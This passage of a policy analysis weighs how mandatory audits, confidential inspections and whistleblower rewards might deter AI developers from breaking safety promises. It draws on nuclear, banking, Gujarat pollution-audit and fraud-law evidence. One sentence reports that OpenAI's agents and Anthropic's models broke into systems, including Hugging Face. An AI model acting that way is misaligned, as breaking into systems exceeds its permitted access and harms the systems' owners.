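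The strongest reply to these worries is that voluntary openness hasn't worked as well as the model predicts. The California Legislature found that not all developers' reporting was consistent and sufficient, and New York's lawmakers used almost the same words. On 16 September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations urged senators to make independent audits mandatory, arguing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The letter is advocacy and doesn't measure how much testing a duty might discourage. But the 11 companies that scored zero for documenting the security of their model weights show that developers often don't disclose fully when they are free to stay silent. A duty to report would do less damage to voluntary openness if that openness is already patchy.

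### Which duties reach every buyer?

| Duty | Who learns first | Do all buyers get the same signal about a named developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | An authority | No, unless officials act publicly |
| Internal risk summary | An authority | No |
| Yearly summary of incidents | Lawmakers and the governor | No, because it names no developer |
| Report on a new model | Everyone | Yes, but in the developer's own words |
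| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer, then everyone | Yes, an auditor's verdict with redactions |
| Evaluator's report under Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department | No, unless the department goes to court publicly |

An authority that can impose a large enough loss by itself can deter a breach without relying on buyers to react. The Commerce Department might have that power under Anthropic's draft, since a court order could keep a model off the market. State officials have less power. Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so its audit will deter breaches worth more than that to the developer mainly through how customers and investors respond to the published verdict.

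The invented numbers from the five-buyer example show how much this could matter. Suppose the auditor reports a material deviation after 60% of breaches and 5% of compliant releases, a year later in each case. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a $1 million fine after every report would deter only breaches that saved the developer less than about $500,000. A boycott that cost the developer $100 million after every report would deter breaches that saved up to $49.5 million, including skipping tests to save $30 million.

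Requiring the auditor to report only "material" deviations could undo this deterrent. If the auditor dismissed half of the deviations as immaterial, the boycott would deter only breaches that saved less than about $25 million, and the developer would skip its tests. An auditor that had to list every promised test and say whether the developer ran it would have much less room to dismiss deviations.

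## Have confidential inspection and whistleblowing changed conduct in other industries?

No AI developer has yet been through a compulsory audit like the one Illinois will require from 2028, so evidence on whether such schemes change conduct has to come from other industries. American nuclear companies have inspected each other for more than 40 years, bank supervisors have long given banks confidential ratings, and economists have studied pollution audits in India and employees who report fraud.

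### Nuclear plants that grade each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. INPO sends experienced nuclear staff, some on loan from other companies, to each plant about every two years and grades it from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but the companies' chief executives hear them at a closed annual meeting.

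This meeting solves the problem that defeated the five buyers. The chief executives hear the grades together, so the grades are a public signal among the people who can put pressure on a badly run plant, even though electricity customers never see them. Some pressure doesn't depend on the group. The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers the grades when it sets premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can shut a plant.

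Chief executives also have a reason to care about plants they don't own. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the companies committed to INPO because they recognised that each company's actions affect all the others. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator has to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers.

Companies have less reason to police each other when they could win the customers of one that has an accident. In an invented example, an accident at one of five companies would cost each of the others $1 billion, and skipping a safety check raises the chance of an accident by one percentage point. If one company skips the check to save $30 million, the other four expect to lose $10 million each, so they have good reason to press it to do the check. But if an accident would also bring each of them $1.5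 billion in profit from the offender's former customers, each would expect to gain $5 million overall and would have no financial reason to object. AI developers compete for the same customers, unlike power companies in Ohio and Georgia, which could hardly hope to take over each other's.

INPO has still needed the regulator's backing. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty, and early the next year INPO sent the owner's board a damning assessment. The company's president and its chief executive both left soon afterwards.

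Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the nuclear industry's transformation after Three Mile Island as a surprising success for self-regulation. It is hard to say how much of this change INPO caused, because every company with an operating reactor joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years.

Private inspection may also have weakened public oversight. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, examined whether the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight, and INPO's warnings to the industry in place of its own notices.

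INPO's visits also did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there discovered that leaking coolant had eaten through nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving about a quarter of an inch of metal (Lochbaum 2017, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor.

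Like the nuclear companies, AI developers are few, and only five have testing agreements with CAISI. One developer's failure can also hurt the others to some extent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic also came under pressure to accept outside evaluators, though partly because of its own models' break-ins.

The AI industry lacks most of the other conditions. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists several in slides for a presentation at Stanford: a single accident transformed the nuclear industry, its companies were regional and competed less, their technology was essentially identical, and they had no trade secrets to protect. AI developers have no joint insurer or compulsory accident pool, and no agency licenses them to operate. If engineers from Google inspected OpenAI, they would see what OpenAI most wants to hide from Google. An institute with its own permanent inspectors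 could reduce this problem, but it would still have to persuade rivals to punish each other without breaking antitrust law.

### Secret ratings and published stress tests for banks

American bank supervisors also grade banks from 1 to 5. They share the grade only with the bank's managers and directors, so investors can't respond to a bad grade unless they infer it. The supervisors have to act on the evidence themselves, for example by ordering the bank to raise capital (the owners' money that absorbs its losses).

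*Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) compares how well supervisors and investors predicted changes in the condition of large American bank holding companies. Although inspectors can read a bank's loan files, supervisors were generally less accurate than either the stock market or the bond market. They did better only when their assessment came from a recent visit to the bank.

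The supervisors' assessments still contained information that would have helped bond rating agencies predict changes in a bank's condition, and the agencies' ratings would have helped the supervisors. Berger and colleagues think that differing incentives may explain part of the pattern, since supervisors mostly worry about a bank getting worse, while shareholders also care about it doing better. Other studies have found that examinations often uncover problems before investors do, and that share prices react to changes in supposedly secret ratings. Investors may have noticed the bank changing its behaviour, or somebody may have leaked the rating.

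In May 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve published the results of stress tests that estimated how much the 19 largest American bank holding companies would lose in a deep recession. It named ten that needed more capital and said how much each needed, about $75 billion in total. By the November deadline, nine of the ten had raised enough, and the tenth, the car lender GMAC, needed more money from the Treasury.

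The economists Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares fell at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner later found that the tested banks' share prices moved more than usual, and trading in their shares increased, when the Fed published its results.

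The capital-raising is weaker evidence that publication worked than it appears. The supervisors had ordered the banks to raise the money, and could have given that order privately. The Treasury had also promised to supply capital to any bank that couldn't find it elsewhere, and markets recovered during 2009. Publication probably made the money easier to raise, because investors no longer had to guess how much capital the banks needed.

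A confidential evaluation of an AI developer could go out of date faster than a bank inspection, since a developer may release several models a year. METR's continuing presence inside Anthropic deals with this problem better than a single test before a release. Markets are also less likely to supply the missing information. The price of a bank's bonds depends heavily on whether its loans are sound, but nobody trades a security whose price depends mainly on whether a developer kept its safety promises.

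Bank supervisors have a legal right to inspect, which CAISI lacks, and they can eventually measure outcomes by seeing which loans are repaid. Banks also share liability by paying premiums for the federal insurance that protects depositors. Oversight of AI developers has none of these features. But the main argument for keeping bank ratings secret hardly applies to AI developers. A bad rating could start a run and cause the failure of a bank that would otherwise have survived, whereas an AI developer's model doesn't become more dangerous when customers leave.

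With the developers' agreement but no new powers, CAISI could give all five developers' models the same test and publish the results by name on the same day, as in the stress tests. Responders could then compare the developers, a comparison that METR's pilot tried to prevent.

### Who chooses the pollution inspector in Gujarat?

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its emissions. An auditor could lose its licence for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But a factory could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about $480, while a proper audit of a typical factory would have cost about $800.

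Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The 240 in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
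2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure a random fifth of the readings.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent engineers to check control factories without warning the auditors. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors in the control group had reported 7% of factories above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors had placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a factory would look compliant without attracting attention. Only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

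The table covers all the air and water pollutants. Its last row assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, so it shows the most that a clean report could be worth as evidence.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Random assignment, central payment and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
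| Clean reports that were true, at most | 66% | 92% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm reported more violations at factories that hadn't hired it, so the results don't depend on more honest firms having joined the new system.

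The factories responded to truthful audits by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's, a 28% reduction according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extremely dirty factories in the control group account for some of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

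The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. Duflo and colleagues trace this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where emissions were over ten times the limit. Better information changed conduct where a severe penalty was likely.

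The experiment was too small to test the four changes separately. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new scheme got it at the same time. The researchers also think the changes depend on each other. An auditor with a higher fee and no checks could keep the money without reporting more accurately, and one that has to find its own clients would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

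Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the choice. J-PAL, the research network that ran the work, also describes two later projects. In the city of Surat, factories with continuous emissions monitors joined a market for pollution permits and cut their emissions by 20% to 30% compared with factories under the old rules. In the neighbouring state of Maharashtra, officials published star ratings for large polluters. Early results suggest that the regulator was more likely to take formal legal steps against a plant once it had a public rating, so publication may have influenced the regulator as well as the polluters. By contrast, inspecting factories more often improved compliance only modestly and at considerable cost, according to a summary of the team's research on Grantome, a database of research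 grants.

This is the strongest evidence of the four, and it counts against the Illinois audit, in which the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as in Gujarat's old system. That system failed even though it limited how long an auditor could keep a client.

AI auditing may be less corrupt than that. An organisation like METR has a reputation to lose, and journalists would read its report on a famous company much more closely than anyone read a dye factory's audit. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in concentrated markets, but think recent American experience shows that reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

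Random assignment would be harder with five developers and a handful of qualified auditors, some of which might have worked for a rival developer. Auditors also need time to learn a company's systems, so an assignment might have to last several years. Spot checks would be easier to copy. If a second team rechecked a random fifth of an auditor's answers, it would have a 67% chance of rechecking at least one of five misreported answers.

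Rechecking works for pollution because two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings. It would work for checking whether a developer ran a given test before release, since a second team can consult the same logs, but it would work badly for judging whether safeguards are adequate, because two honest teams may disagree. Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a factory's electricity, whereas Illinois relies on fines that a large developer could easily afford.

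### Employees who report fraud

Researchers can't randomly assign whistleblowers to companies, so the evidence on whistleblowing is harder to interpret. Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* compared companies whose employees had made allegations with similar companies whose employees hadn't. After the allegations, the accused companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively, and the effect lasted at least two years after the year of the allegation.

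POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* reports that the sample came from 317 listed companies where an employee had complained to the Labor Department about retaliation between 2003 and 2010. It therefore leaves out employees who weren't punished, or who were and never complained. The accused companies were probably already unusual, since *Whistle Blowing Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences*, another study of alleged financial misconduct, found that its accused companies differed from others in ways that led employees to speak up. If employees tend to complain when misconduct is at its worst, it would probably have fallen somewhat even without their complaints.

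Wilde's method also can't show whether fear of whistleblowers changes conduct at companies that nobody has accused. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created rewards for people who report securities fraud, but Berger and Lee point out that it applied to nearly all listed companies at once, which left no obvious control group. They instead studied earlier state laws that paid whistleblowers for reporting fraud affecting the state's pension fund. A company became exposed to a state's law if that state's fund owned its shares, and states adopted these laws at different times between 1987 and 2010.

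Exposure to a state law reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%, according to Lee's dissertation. When the federal rewards began, companies that the state laws had not covered reduced their F-scores by up to 22%, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*. An F-score uses a company's accounts to estimate how likely they are to be misstated, so managers could lower their company's score without becoming more honest. Still, these results are better evidence of deterrence than a comparison of accused and unaccused companies, because the laws' timing had little to do with any one company's conduct.

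Rewards also make people report more. Under the False Claims Act, an employee who learns that a company is defrauding the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied more than 5,000 of these lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals court rulings made suing more rewarding in some parts of the country but not others. Because the judges who made those rulings were assigned at random, this comes close to a natural experiment.

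Courts bound by the rulings received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated the average complaint there for 36.5% longer, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by about 3%. These 2021 results suggest that the additional lawsuits were no worse than the usual ones. An earlier version, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, reported that only 30% of the lawsuits were settled, which raised the worry that rewards attract baseless claims. The 2021 version also found that employees were no less likely to raise the problem inside the company first. But it measures how much people reported, and doesn't show that companies cheated less as a result.

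It also reports that more than a third of the employees said in their lawsuits that their employer had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. Whistleblowers' incomes were up to 8.6% lower than those of similar colleagues, a loss of about $6,500 a year. The reward they could expect, about $140,000, would cover that loss for more than 20 years. An AI engineer earning $557,000 a year, the median reported for Anthropic, would lose about $48,000 a year at the same rate, so the same reward would cover less than three years.

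Neither California's SB 53 nor Senator Grassley's bill rewards reporting, and the EU directive doesn't require a reward. If California paid 15% to 30% of its maximum $1 million penalty, an engineer would get $150,000 to $300,000, enough to cover three to six years of the estimated loss. Spagnolo and Nyreröd's *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* reviews the wider research on rewards and calls it "rather encouraging". But a large reward might tempt an employee to delay reporting a small breach until it became an expensive one.

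In the study that compared accused companies with others, companies' share prices fell by an average of 2.8% over five days, relative to the market, when employees publicly accused them of wrongdoing. The fall was 7.3% when the allegation was that managers had manipulated earnings. For a developer worth $100 billion, a 2.8% fall would be $2.8 billion, about 90 times the $30 million that it saves by skipping its tests in the five-buyer example. Investors might react much less to a skipped safety test, because it doesn't show that the company's reported revenue is false. Lee and Qin found that accused companies also paid their auditors significantly more, whether or not the allegation had any substance.

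Researchers can study fraud law across thousands of companies. An agency can recover large sums under that law, and a company may later have to correct its accounts. Researchers may never be able to estimate a figure like Lee's 7% for AI developers, because there are only a few of them and no agreed measure of a broken safety promise.

The False Claims Act might already cover some safety promises, though. If a developer sold its model to a federal agency and knowingly lied about a safety test that the contract required, an employee could try to sue on the government's behalf. The company can owe three times the government's loss. If the court found that the government had lost the full value of a $100 million contract, the damages would be $300 million, of which the employee would receive $45 million to $90 million. Proving such a loss would be difficult if the model had worked well and caused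 no harm. Agencies could make the loss easier to prove by stating in the contract how much of the price pays for the promised tests.
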